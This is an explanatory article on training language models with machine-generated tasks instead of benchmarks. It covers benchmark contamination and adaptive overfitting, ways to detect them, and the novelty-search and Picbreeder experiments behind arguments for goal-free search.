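# Training language models on generated tasks instead of benchmarks: the arguments and the evidence on overfitting

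## What benchmark-free training is, and what overfitting to a test suite means

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, compare their models by scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed, named set of test tasks with a scoring rule, such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. An evaluation suite is the collection of benchmarks that a developer or the whole field uses to judge models. Developers also use the scores to decide how to build the next model, so the scores can rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure.

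Benchmark-free training, proposed as a way to avoid overfitting to a test suite, means training and selecting models without using benchmark items, data modelled on them, or benchmark scores. Instead, a program or another model keeps generating new tasks, and the model in training learns by solving them. The idea borrows from the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who argued from experiments in artificial evolution that a search sometimes gets further when it is not guided by its goal. A model trained this way may still overfit to the program or model that generates its tasks.

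### How a language model is made

Most of the computation in training goes into pretraining. The model processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and training adjusts its internal numbers so that it predicts the next word or piece of a word. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, shows a large base model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It produces George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and assorted fragments of web pages.

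Post-training turns a pretrained model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, it shifts towards answers that people like better, which mostly affects style. The newest method, and the most relevant here, is reinforcement learning with verifiable (checkable) rewards.

In this kind of training, a model might be asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A small program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For coding tasks, the program runs the model's code against a set of tests. Training samples several answers to each of many questions, adjusts the model to make the correct ones more likely, and repeats the process, often with the same questions. Nobody has to show the model a solution. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic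 Coding Tasks* (2026) calls this method a standard stage in training coding agents, which are models that carry out software work over many steps.

If the model always or never solves a problem, all its sampled answers earn the same reward, so training does not favour any of them over the others. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. As the model improves, these problems become too easy, so this kind of training needs a steady supply of new ones at the right difficulty. This is a practical reason to have machines write the problems, apart from any concern about benchmarks.

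A generated task is a training task that comes with a way of scoring answers and is written by a program or a model rather than taken from a benchmark. The program or model that writes it is the task generator. The simplest generator is a script that draws random numbers and prints an arithmetic puzzle and its answer. A more elaborate one is the large "scientist" model in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026), which wrote a question, a reference answer and a short Python function that scores attempts.

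### Where benchmark scores come in

Benchmarks influence nearly every part of model development. According to Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, developers use benchmark scores to choose the mixture of training data, the settings of the training run, and which checkpoint (a saved snapshot of the model during training) to release. Benchmark information can also enter through the reward, because MATH and GSM8K, two mathematics benchmarks, come with official training sets whose problems developers can use directly in reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that practising on problems from the same source as the test is very different from getting good at the test by studying mathematics in general.

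AI developers call this "hillclimbing", which means repeatedly making a model a little better at a chosen set of benchmarks. According to Lambert, laboratories hillclimb on about 50 benchmarks and then publish scores on the public ones. None discloses which public benchmarks it held out as a real test, so an outsider can't tell whether a published score comes from a held-out benchmark or one the laboratory hillclimbed on.

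### Three degrees of "benchmark-free"

People use the label "benchmark-free" for three claims that rule out very different things. The weakest is that the training data contains no test items. A stronger one adds that it contains no data modelled on the benchmark. The strongest adds that nobody used benchmark scores to make any decisions.

In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) tested whether training on leaked benchmark questions raises scores only on those questions or on the rest of the benchmark too. They fine-tuned models on general instruction data plus a small number of benchmark questions, and trained clean counterparts without those questions. After seeing each leaked question three times, Mistral-7B scored 98% on the leaked questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, while its clean counterpart scored 29%. Rewording the questions barely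 changed the result (97% against 25%), so a developer who searches the training data only for exact copies can miss most of the problem. On other TruthfulQA questions, which the model had not seen in any wording, it still scored 86% against 27%.

On MMLU, accuracy on leaked questions again rose sharply, from 45% to 89%, but accuracy on unseen questions rose only from 41% to 48%. Unseen questions probably improved less than on TruthfulQA because TruthfulQA questions share a trick (the tempting answer is wrong), while MMLU questions cover dozens of subjects. If so, keeping test items out of training gives little protection against inflated scores on a uniform benchmark, but quite a lot on a varied one.

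Overfitting through selection by score is harder to see, because no benchmark data has to enter the training set. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the result adaptive overfitting. Developers test, adjust and test again, and information about the benchmark leaks into the model through their decisions. Part of the effect is purely statistical. According to Lambert's figures, repeated runs of the same model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, produce scores with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If a team reports the best score from twenty equally good checkpoints, that score will be nearly 3 points too high on average, even without cheating, because the highest of twenty random draws is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean.

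A second run would expose that error, but not luck with the questions themselves. A checkpoint that happens to suit the 200 questions in a benchmark will suit them just as well next time. In its 2026 report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions from which they came. If a model would answer 70% of that wider population correctly, its score on a random sample of 200 has a standard error of about 3 points.

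Hardly any system is benchmark-free in the strongest sense. Dai and colleagues come close because they chose their final models by performance on generated tasks, without consulting benchmarks. But they started from released models, whose makers do consult benchmarks. "Benchmark-free" usually describes only the training added to an existing model, rather than the model's whole history.

### Benchleaking, benchmaxxing and ordinary overfitting

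*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways in which a benchmark score can mislead. Benchleaking means that the benchmark's own test items entered the training data, so the score partly reflects recall. Benchmaxxing means optimising towards the benchmark without using its test items, by writing similar problems, tuning to its answer format or guessing what its grader rewards. Chai and colleagues would count training data from the same distribution as a form of contamination, whereas Qin and colleagues call it benchmaxxing. Qin and colleagues' usage is more helpful here because the two faults call for different evidence.

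If a model writes out test items that were not in its prompt, that is direct evidence of benchleaking. Qin and colleagues let base models keep generating after they had answered a question, and some went on to write out the next test items in order, in one case reproducing a typo from the original. Benchmaxxing leaves no such trace, but it shows up as a high score that drops on fresh variants, which are newly written or altered tasks of the same kind that the model cannot have seen.

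Ordinary overfitting is an older and broader problem than overfitting to a test suite. A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training tasks that do not hold elsewhere, which can happen without a benchmark. Lambert recounts an experiment in which models learned to follow directions through city streets. The training tasks used absolute directions (north, east), and the test used left and right. Before this training, the model chose the correct step 80.8% of the time on the left-and-right version. Supervised fine-tuning on the north-and-east version reduced that to 1.3%. The model had become something like a lookup table from phrases to compass points. Reinforcement learning on the same task instead raised accuracy on the left-and-right version from 80.8% to 91.8%.

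That experiment is directly relevant to generated tasks because every task generator has quirks, such as recurring phrasings, a typical length, a limited range of answers, and a scoring function that misses some errors. A model can earn reward by learning these quirks. How much it does so seems to depend on the training method as well as the tasks, so a bad result with one method is not enough to judge generated tasks in general.

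### A four-way comparison

Testing a model before and after training on generated tasks can distinguish most of these cases, by showing which of four sets of tasks it improves on: new tasks from the same generator, a benchmark, fresh variants of that benchmark, and far tasks, which resemble neither the benchmark nor the generated tasks.

The figures below are invented. Each is the percentage of 500 tasks solved, for one starting model and four imaginary training runs.

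| Invented example | Generated tasks | Benchmark | Fresh variants | Far tasks | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 52 | 50 | 30 | |
| Run A | 78 | 53 | 50 | 31 | Overfitting to the generator |
| Run B | 75 | 66 | 51 | 30 | Suspected leakage |
| Run C | 77 | 63 | 61 | 31 | Skill at a task type |
| Run D | 74 | 61 | 60 | 38 | Evidence of general capability |

Run A gained 38 points on its generator's tasks and nothing worth mentioning anywhere else. With 500 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the difference between two such scores about 3.2, so a change of one point means nothing. Run D's gain of 8 points on far tasks is about 2.7 standard errors, which is respectable but not overwhelming. (Testing both models on the same 500 tasks, and comparing them task by task, usually tightens these margins.)

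Run B is odd because it trained on generated tasks, yet it gained 14 points on the benchmark and only 1 on fresh variants of it. One possible explanation is that the generator is itself a language model that memorised the benchmark and unintentionally wrote its questions into the training data. Another is that the team kept the checkpoint with the best benchmark score. A third is that training tuned the model narrowly to details that the fresh variants happen to change. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations, which is why the table uses the word "suspected". Lambert likewise argues that a drop on altered versions of a benchmark does not confirm contamination. Stronger evidence would require searching the generated tasks for test items or showing that the model recites them.

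The comparison uses gains rather than raw scores because fresh variants may be harder than the originals, in which case a lower score on them wouldn't show overfitting. Subtracting the starting model's score on the same tasks removes most of that problem, but the comparison then detects only what the new training added. If the starting model had already memorised the benchmark, its benchmark score would start high and have little room to rise.

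Real results will rarely fall so neatly into rows. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) trained a model on 64 seed problems and measured its gains at four increasing distances from them. The gains shrank with distance. Reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning on the nearer problems, but all the methods performed about the same on the farthest ones. Some shrinkage is therefore normal. If a gain of 34 points on generated tasks falls to 3 on far tasks, the drop itself is not alarming, and the important question is whether the 3-point gain differs from zero.

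All of this depends on what counts as "far", and there is no agreed way to measure it. *CrossEnv* (2026), a study of generated tasks for agents, compared the instructions in test and training tasks by their similarity in meaning. That measure is easy to compute and repeat, but the same trick can solve two tasks whose instructions seem unrelated. The study also varied structure, testing on tasks whose reference solutions took up to 28 tool calls when no training task had needed more than 14. Another safeguard is to test on benchmarks released after the training data was collected, though this protects more against leakage than against similarity between test and training tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* tested one trained model on six outside benchmarks, including four released after its training data was collected, and the improvement also held on those four.

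### Reading a gain on far tasks

Even a solid gain on far tasks doesn't show what the model learned. Lambert cites cases in which a score fell from 60% to nearly zero because the model's usual answer format didn't match the expected one. Training on almost any checkable task could fix such a habit and raise scores on all kinds of benchmarks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* reports a related but less trivial case, in which the untrained model's median failed run on one benchmark already passed 86% of the tests it needed to pass. Such a model can improve a lot by learning to finish and check its work, without learning anything new about programming. That improvement is general and useful to someone who wants the software fixed, but it is weaker evidence that training taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

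A measure called pass@k helps to separate the two. It is the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves, so pass@1 is the ordinary score. Making exactly k attempts per task gives a noisy estimate. The usual method is to make a larger number of attempts n, count the c that succeed, and compute for each task

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn from the n without replacement, are all failures. With 10 attempts, 2 of them successful, and k = 3, it is 56/120, so pass@3 is about 53%. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks.

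If training raises pass@1 but not pass@100, the model has become more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally. If pass@100 rises too, the model is solving tasks it had practically never solved before. This inference fails on tasks where guessing often succeeds. On four-option multiple-choice questions, for example, a program that picks at random has a pass@10 of 94%. Guessing also inflates Coverage, the share of questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. Eight random guessers would cover 90% of such a test.

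## Evolution experiments in which ignoring the goal worked better

The argument that a search can get further by ignoring its goal rests largely on experiments with tiny neural networks that steered simulated robots or drew pictures. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) reported the best-known ones, which used evolutionary algorithms. An evolutionary algorithm tests each candidate solution in a population, selects some as parents, and fills the next generation with slightly altered copies of them. Normally, a formula called the fitness function determines the parents by scoring how close each candidate came to the goal. Lehman and Stanley replaced that formula with one that ignores the goal and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

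### Deception in a maze

In the main experiment, each candidate was a small network that drove a robot through a maze. The network received the distance to the nearest walls from six sensors and the rough direction of the goal from four more, and it controlled the robot's turning and speed. The ordinary fitness score was a constant minus the robot's distance from the goal when time ran out.

The mazes contained dead ends that led towards the goal but stopped short of it, and a robot that drove into one scored well. A robot that had mastered the first part of the real route, which heads away from the goal, scored badly, and the algorithm discarded it. This problem is called deception, which means that a measure of progress steers the search away from the steps that lead to the goal. The discarded robot was a stepping stone, an intermediate result that the search needs even though it doesn't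 look like progress. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a Chinese finger trap, in which you have to push your fingers together before you can pull them out.

Lehman and Stanley's working definition is looser than this picture suggests. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm, guided by the goal, won't reach that goal in a reasonable time. By that definition, people discover that a problem is deceptive when goal-based search fails. A maze built to be deceptive can therefore show that deception exists, but not how common it is. Researchers had disagreed about that for years. Lehman and Stanley cite some who thought the field overrated deception, and one who thought only deceptive problems were challenging.

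### How novelty search works

Novelty search, their alternative, rewards behaviour for being new. Someone first has to decide what counts as a behaviour. For the maze, Lehman and Stanley chose the robot's final position, so two robots that ended in the same corner counted as the same however they had got there. The algorithm then scores each new robot x by its average distance from the k most similar behaviours so far:

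ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

Here μ₁ is the robot whose behaviour is closest to that of x, μ₂ is the next closest, and so on. These neighbours can come from the current population or from an archive of earlier robots. In the maze, dist is the squared straight-line distance between two robots' final positions. If k is 3, a robot that stops 2, 3 and 4 units from its nearest neighbours scores (4 + 9 + 16)/3, or about 9.7. A robot that reaches an unvisited corridor and stops 20, 21 and 25 units from its nearest neighbours scores about 489 and is far more likely to become a parent.

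Any robot whose score exceeds a set threshold also enters the archive. Without an archive, the population could drift back to a corner it had abandoned and earn credit for it again. The program uses the goal only to decide when to stop, by checking whether a robot has finished within five units of it.

A robot that crashes into the same wall as hundreds of earlier robots scores almost nothing, so the search does not simply wander at random. Once earlier robots have reached the easy end points, a new one can score only by getting round an obstacle. The underlying algorithm, NEAT, also starts with very small networks and adds connections gradually, so simple behaviours tend to appear before complicated ones.

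### With walls and without

Lehman and Stanley compared choosing parents by closeness to the goal, by novelty, and at random. They used a medium and a hard maze, and allowed each run up to 250,000 evaluations, where one evaluation is one robot's attempt. They also ran goal-based search and novelty search on the hard maze with two outer walls removed.

| Runs that solved the maze | Novelty search | Goal-based search | Random selection |
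|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

On the medium maze, goal-based search always reached the goal, but it needed 56,334 evaluations on average, compared with 18,274 for novelty search. On the hard maze, it did no better than choosing parents at random, while novelty search nearly always succeeded, after 35,109 evaluations on average. Both searches used the same algorithm, robot and settings, so the goal-based score caused the failure on the hard maze.

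The open maze lacked two walls, so robots could drive off into unlimited empty space, where every slightly different heading ends somewhere new. A robot could keep scoring as novel without ever learning to turn a corner. Novelty search went from almost always succeeding to almost always failing, which implies that it had depended on the outer walls. They kept the set of possible end points small enough that a search spreading out over it would soon cover the goal. Lehman and Stanley are right that goal-based search was no better an option, but novelty search's remaining 5-to-2 lead means little, because a split at least that lopsided would turn up more than four times in ten if the two methods were equally good.

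### A walking robot

Lehman and Stanley also tried to make a simulated two-legged robot walk, a standard problem that nobody had designed to be deceptive. The robot's network sensed only whether each foot was touching the ground, and it controlled the hips and knees for 15 simulated seconds. Nearly all the early networks fell over, so scoring them by distance could reward the longest fall. Novelty search instead rewarded new ways of falling, until the robots had tried all the easy ones and had to stay upright to do anything different.

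Over 50 runs of each method, the best walker from each run covered an average of 4.04 metres with novelty search and 2.88 metres with goal-based search. The single best walker went 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with goal-based search. More than 40% of the goal-based runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps.

The result is solid, but novelty search was less independent of the goal here than its name suggests. Lehman and Stanley described each robot's behaviour by its position at every second, relative to its starting point. A robot that walks a long way ends up far from all the robots that fell near the start, so a long walk earns a high novelty score almost automatically. The search itself did not use the goal, but picking out the best walker from each run still required measuring distance.

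Lehman and Stanley themselves warn against concluding that novelty search is the better method. It does not reward refining a solution once it has found one, so they suggest using a goal-based search to tune its rough solutions.

### Pictures that nobody had asked for

In both experiments, the successful networks from novelty search were also much smaller than those from goal-based search. The walking networks averaged 88 connections, compared with 273 for goal-based search. This led Woolley and Stanley (2011) to ask, in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, whether pursuing a goal can make a solution worse even when the search succeeds.

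Their material came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. For each picture, a small network computed the brightness of each point from its coordinates. A visitor picked the most appealing of 15 pictures, got a new set of altered copies, and repeated this until there was a picture worth publishing. Other visitors could then continue breeding from that picture. People bred recognisable cars, faces and butterflies, although the site had no overall target. The ancestors of one well-known picture, the Skull, looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

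Woolley and Stanley used each of six of these pictures as a target for the same algorithm, replacing the visitors' choices with an automatic score for resemblance. They ran 20 attempts per target. The algorithm reproduced the simplest picture in 14 attempts, a crescent in 11 and an eye in one. It never reproduced the other three, which included the Skull. Visitors had reached the Skull in 74 generations of 15 pictures, or about 1,100 pictures along its line of descent, while each automated attempt went through 4.5 million pictures.

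Even the successful copies of the crescent were clumsy, averaging 26 connections when the original needed 7. Woolley and Stanley attribute this to scoring by resemblance, which rewards patching the picture bit by bit, and each patch makes the network larger. A visitor who likes symmetry can instead settle the overall structure early and build on it.

To test whether their resemblance score was to blame, they supplied the correct wiring for the simplest picture and let evolution tune only the five connection strengths. With this change, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They also argue that a more accurate score would have made success less likely. The eye's ancestors looked nothing like an eye for about the first seven generations, so a score that measured resemblance more accurately would have rated them lower.

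The comparison between 74 generations and 30,000 is less fair than it looks, though. Woolley and Stanley chose the Skull afterwards from a site whose visitors eventually published nearly 10,000 pictures, and the 74 generations exclude every line that led nowhere. They concede that the algorithm had found the Skull only once, and that even a person trying to breed one from scratch would almost certainly fail. They reply that Picbreeder's achievement was a steady supply of interesting pictures rather than any particular one. That is reasonable, but it changes the claim from finding a picture specified beforehand to finding many good ones without a target.

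Pursuing a target can work even for these pictures. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, note that evolution towards a single target fails on them, but that gradient descent works well if the network's wiring is fixed in advance. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all the connection strengths in whatever direction reduces the error. So Woolley and Stanley found a problem with using one kind of search to pursue a target. Developers train language models by gradient descent, so it is an open question whether the finding applies to them.

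### AI agents in place of the visitors

Picbreeder's visitors had taste as well as no common target, and Woolley and Stanley's experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Earle and colleagues rebuilt the site and replaced the visitors with vision-language models, which process both pictures and text. In each session, an agent with no assigned target started from an earlier picture or from scratch, bred pictures for 20 generations and published the result with a title. Each run consisted of 2,000 sessions, and the team repeated each setting six times.

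Under the default settings, the agents published dozens of slight variations on the same few forms. Earle and colleagues measured how varied each collection was, first by how the pictures looked and then by short descriptions of them. The agents scored 0.614 on looks and 0.696 on descriptions, almost the same as a control that made every choice at random (0.612 and 0.692). The human collection scored 0.681 and 0.730. The agents did better than the random control at producing recognisable objects, and came close to the human level.

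Replacing a quarter of the agents' choices with random ones made the pictures more varied without making them less recognisable, but more randomness did harm. Drawing from a pool of 1,000 written personalities raised the two variety scores to 0.665 and 0.734, about the human level. Part of that gain doesn't reflect meaningful variety, because 10 to 20% of the pictures in those collections were noisy patterns that mean nothing to a person but raise the score based on descriptions. With only ten personalities, each agent tended to settle into its own narrow range of pictures. One agent, whose prompt mentioned the dry red of terracotta clay, produced nearly identical red swatches.

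Removing the target was therefore not enough to reproduce what the visitors had done. Something still has to choose which accidents are worth pursuing, and these agents made choices that were too similar. A stronger model may not fix this by itself, since Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The replication gives some support to Woolley and Stanley's other claim, that the way a search finds a solution affects how the solution works inside, but the evidence is a comparison of only three pictures of skulls. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a summary by the company where several of the researchers work, the agents bred one of the skulls, and it changed smoothly when the team slightly altered the network behind it. A skull made by gradient descent was more fractured, and the one that people had bred was the cleanest of the three.

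### How much the description of behaviour gives away

The strongest technical criticism of novelty search is that the designer has to know something about the task to choose a description of behaviour, as Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) argue in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*. The designer has to know that the robot's final position affects success, even without knowing how.

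The demonstration used a grid 100 squares wide, with the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite one. Each candidate was a set of four points, and only one of them had to reach the goal. When the description of a candidate covered just that point, novelty search needed 63,440 evaluations on average. When it covered all four, 29 of 70 runs had not reached the goal after two million evaluations, because the search kept finding new arrangements of the other three points, which didn't matter.

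Kistemaker and Whiteson then folded the grid in half, so that any two squares that met counted as the same behaviour. Folding it along the line from start to goal pairs squares equally far from the goal, and this cut the average to 27,427 evaluations. Folding it along the other diagonal leaves the same number of distinct behaviours but puts the goal on top of the start, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. They conclude that finding a good description "may be as difficult as solving the optimization problem itself".

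Lehman and Stanley had tested some of this themselves, with more reassuring results. In the hard maze, recording 200 positions along the robot's route instead of only the last made no significant difference. Grouping nearby positions together also made no significant difference unless it left 16 or fewer distinct behaviours. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, which treats robots equally far away on opposite sides as the same, successes fell to 11 of 40.

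Kistemaker and Whiteson suspect that the 200 positions did no harm because positions along a route in that maze are strongly correlated with the final one, so they add little new information. On the medium maze, where the correlation was weaker, describing eight positions did worse than describing one. A star-shaped maze was an exception to this pattern: eight positions did better there, and the researchers could only guess why.

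Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty Search*, offer a theory to explain both the successes and the failures. They argue that in the long run novelty search behaves like sampling uniformly at random from the space of behaviours. This is useful because behaviours can't be sampled directly. An algorithm can only alter networks and test what they do, and many different networks do the same thing.

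However, sampling behaviours evenly finds a goal quickly only if the goal takes up a fair share of the space of possible behaviours. Suppose success means landing in the right tenth of the range for each independent feature of behaviour. Sampling evenly then succeeds one time in ten with one feature, and one time in a million with six. In a maze, describing behaviour by final position gives two features, and their range is limited only if outer walls enclose the maze.

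In *When Novelty Is Not Enough* (2011), Cuccu and Gomez used a task with a much larger space of possible solutions. Selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for the goal, as this theory would predict. They also looked at improving an ordinary goal-based search by using novelty to keep the population varied.

Novelty search has kept its advantage in later tests on the original mazes. *Surprise Search Beyond Objectives and Novelty* used the same kind of test for a related method, which rewards unexpected behaviour, and both methods beat goal-based search. Lehman and Stanley also cite a 2009 replication by Jean-Baptiste Mouret, who used a different evolutionary algorithm. In his experiment, novelty alone solved the maze fastest, but combining novelty with the goal found more exact solutions. Researchers disagree about how far the advantage extends beyond small, bounded problems.

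### Minimal criteria

Novelty search can get lost when there are too many ways to be new. One fix is to reward only new behaviours that meet a basic requirement. Lehman and Stanley took this idea from biology, where organisms live in different ways but all have to reproduce. A candidate gets its usual novelty score ρ(x) if it meets the requirement and zero otherwise. For the maze with missing walls, an obvious requirement would be that the robot finish inside the old boundary. Kistemaker and Whiteson report that Lehman and Stanley sped up novelty search with such requirements.

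Unlike a goal, a minimal criterion is only pass or fail. Candidates get no extra credit for passing by a wide margin, so there is less of a gradient that could mislead the search. But someone still has to know enough about the task to choose the criterion, a dependence that Kistemaker and Whiteson had criticized. A criterion that is too strict can also discard stepping stones, as a deceptive goal does. And if no early candidate passes, every score is zero and the algorithm is back to choosing parents at random.

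A person can also guide the search. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, accept that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains, and call the interpretation of their own Picbreeder result controversial. In their system, a user picks out promising robots and then either breeds them once, runs a short novelty search from them, or optimises them towards the goal. On Lehman and Stanley's mazes, this found solutions three to four times faster than novelty search alone. They are wary of mixing the goal back into the score, because a deceptive goal can still mislead the search when it makes up only half the score.

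*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) drops both the description of behaviour and the archive. Mazes and the agents that navigate them evolve together, subject to a minimal criterion. A single run produced a wide range of increasingly complex mazes and agents that could solve them. This avoids Kistemaker and Whiteson's objection, because nobody has to decide which behaviours count as different. But no maze is fixed in advance, so a run can't show whether its agents would do better than goal-based ones on a maze that somebody else chose.

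## Arguments for and against replacing named benchmarks with generated tasks

People who want to train models without benchmarks often treat two arguments as one. The deception argument is that developers who keep only what raises the benchmark score discard stepping stones to general ability that don't raise the score yet. The overfitting argument is that a model can score well without having general ability.

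A score can be faked, and it can lead a search away from better solutions, but either problem can occur without the other. Nobody could fake the score in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, since a robot at zero distance from the goal had solved the maze, but following the score still led the search into dead ends. Chai and colleagues' models got a high score on TruthfulQA from a few leaked questions, which would be a problem even if the score had never steered anyone away from a better model.

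Memorisation and deception also need different remedies. Using new, secret questions for every test would stop models from memorising answers, but it would not prevent deception, where even an accurate measure of closeness to a goal favours the wrong candidates. A developer worried only about deception could keep an old benchmark whose questions have leaked, as long as nobody used it to decide what to build.

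### The deception argument, premise by premise

Stanley and Lehman (2015), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, extended their results with mazes and Picbreeder into a case against organising science, education and invention around goals. Going by the extracts in FoAM's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, an arts and research network's reading notes on the book, the argument runs roughly like this:

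1. Invention is a search through a huge space of possibilities, and an ambitious goal lies many steps away.
2. Most of the steps that lead there don't resemble the goal.
3. A score that measures closeness to the goal therefore doesn't reward those steps, and a search that keeps only high scorers discards them.
4. A search that collects whatever is new and interesting keeps more of them.

If general ability is an ambitious goal and benchmarks measure closeness to it, then choosing models by benchmark score should eventually stall.

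The book supports the claim about resemblance with examples of inventions. Early computers needed vacuum tubes, whose history had nothing to do with computing. Microwave ovens came from the magnetron, a radar component that melted a chocolate bar in Percy Spencer's pocket. But the magnetron's designers were pursuing a goal, which was radar. Such cases show that people pursuing one goal often produce what somebody else needs for another, but not that anyone would have done better without a goal. The book partly accepts this, since it allows individuals their own objectives as long as the whole system has no single one. On that reading, the danger is that every laboratory guides its work with the same evaluation suite.

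The book also exempts modest goals. If the goal is only one stepping stone away, aiming straight for it makes sense.

Stanley and Lehman's claim for novelty search is weaker than their book's title suggests. They generated hundreds of random mazes and found that novelty search also failed as the mazes became more complicated, though later than goal-based search did. They conclude that no method reliably reaches a chosen ambitious target, and that a search without one will find many valuable things that nobody can name in advance. This is little help to a developer who needs a model to write correct tax software. It is more useful for pursuing general ability, because general ability isn't one specific target.

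### The argument about AI research

The book's last chapter applies this argument to AI research. It objects to judging a new algorithm by whether it beats established ones, because early performance is a poor guide to what an idea may lead to. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Lehman, updates the argument. One of its cases is machine translation. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical systems had been tuned for years and dominated the benchmarks until the mid-2010s. Anyone with a new idea also had to match these mature systems on their own benchmarks.

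Lotfi and colleagues are careful about what this proves. Neural translation did eventually score well on benchmarks, so the harm was delay. All their examples succeeded in the end, and nobody can identify the ideas that never did. They answer that conservationists face the same difficulty, since nobody knows which lost species would have mattered, yet most people still accept the case for biodiversity. The analogy is a fair reason to fund some unfashionable work, but it gives no estimate of how much harm benchmarks have done.

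They also concede that, for capability, decades of experience have built confidence that benchmark performance goes with real progress. Their main worry is about alignment, interpretability and safety, where people still disagree about what success would be. Even there, they propose using several systems of evaluation side by side and do not want to abandon benchmarks. This newer version of the argument therefore offers only modest support for dropping benchmarks to make models more capable.

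### Do scores mislead gradient descent?

A research community selects among ideas much as an evolutionary algorithm selects among robots. Gradient descent instead adjusts a single network and never compares finished candidates. It gets stuck when every small change makes the network worse, but a network with billions of weights has many possible ways out.

The Skull picture from Picbreeder illustrates the difference. Evolution towards it failed every time, while Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) reproduced it exactly with gradient descent in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Gradient descent failed on the sparse network that evolution had produced, and succeeded only after they converted it into a layered network with many more possible connections. One picture can't establish a rule, but this is what one would expect if spare connections offer ways around dead ends,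 and large language models have plenty of spare connections.

Pretraining reduces errors in predicting text, and reinforcement learning increases the reward for correct answers, so gradient descent usually doesn't optimize the benchmark score directly. If the model never solves a problem, the reward is flat and gives no direction for improvement, unlike a deceptive reward, which gives a wrong direction. Training on easier problems of a similar kind can help the model start improving.

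Deception is more plausible one level up, where developers choose data mixtures, training methods and checkpoints, because they keep or discard whole candidates by score. They are likely to discard a mixture that lowers this month's score on a mathematics benchmark by a point, even if it would have made the next stage of training more effective. How often that happens is an empirical question that examples from mazes and the history of radar cannot answer.

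### Fractured representations

Kumar and colleagues, who include Lehman and Stanley, accept that gradient descent can reach the target. They shifted the argument to what state the network is in at that point.

Their copy of the Skull started from the same layered layout as the original, with random weights, and learned to output practically the same picture. Each neuron responds in some way to every point of the image, so its activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the original, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the copy, the neurons' pictures are irregular patchworks through all 12 layers beneath the output, and only the final picture is symmetric. Changing a single weight in the original can widen the mouth or make one eye wink, while doing so in the copy produces a meaningless distortion.

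Kumar and colleagues say the copy has a "fractured entangled representation". "Fractured" means the network handles one idea, such as symmetry, through several separate mechanisms. "Entangled" means mechanisms for unrelated things interfere with each other. The ideal opposite is a "unified factored representation", which has one mechanism for each idea and keeps independent ideas apart. Kumar and colleagues compare the two to spaghetti code and well-organised software, which may produce the same output, though the spaghetti code is harder to extend.

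The order of learning may matter. Symmetry appeared early among the Skull's ancestors, between the 20th and 36th steps, and everything later built on it. Gradient descent fitted both halves at once, and nothing in particular led it to represent them as one thing. A language model is likewise trained on arithmetic and calculus together in pretraining, and may develop makeshift arithmetic that it uses only for calculus.

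If this is right, scores could again be misleading, but in a subtler way. Two models could have the same score but differ greatly in what they can learn next, and a developer who looked only at the score would have no reason to prefer the better learner.

The evidence from language models is much weaker than that from the Skull. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. GPT-4 didn't make that mistake. GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence. Those two tasks differ in grammar as well as subject. Replacing words can make a sentence ungrammatical, and a model trained on text tends to repair it, but a list of numbers has no grammar. Kumar and colleagues count that tendency as entanglement, but we can't learn much about internal structure from a few trials on models that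 OpenAI has long since replaced.

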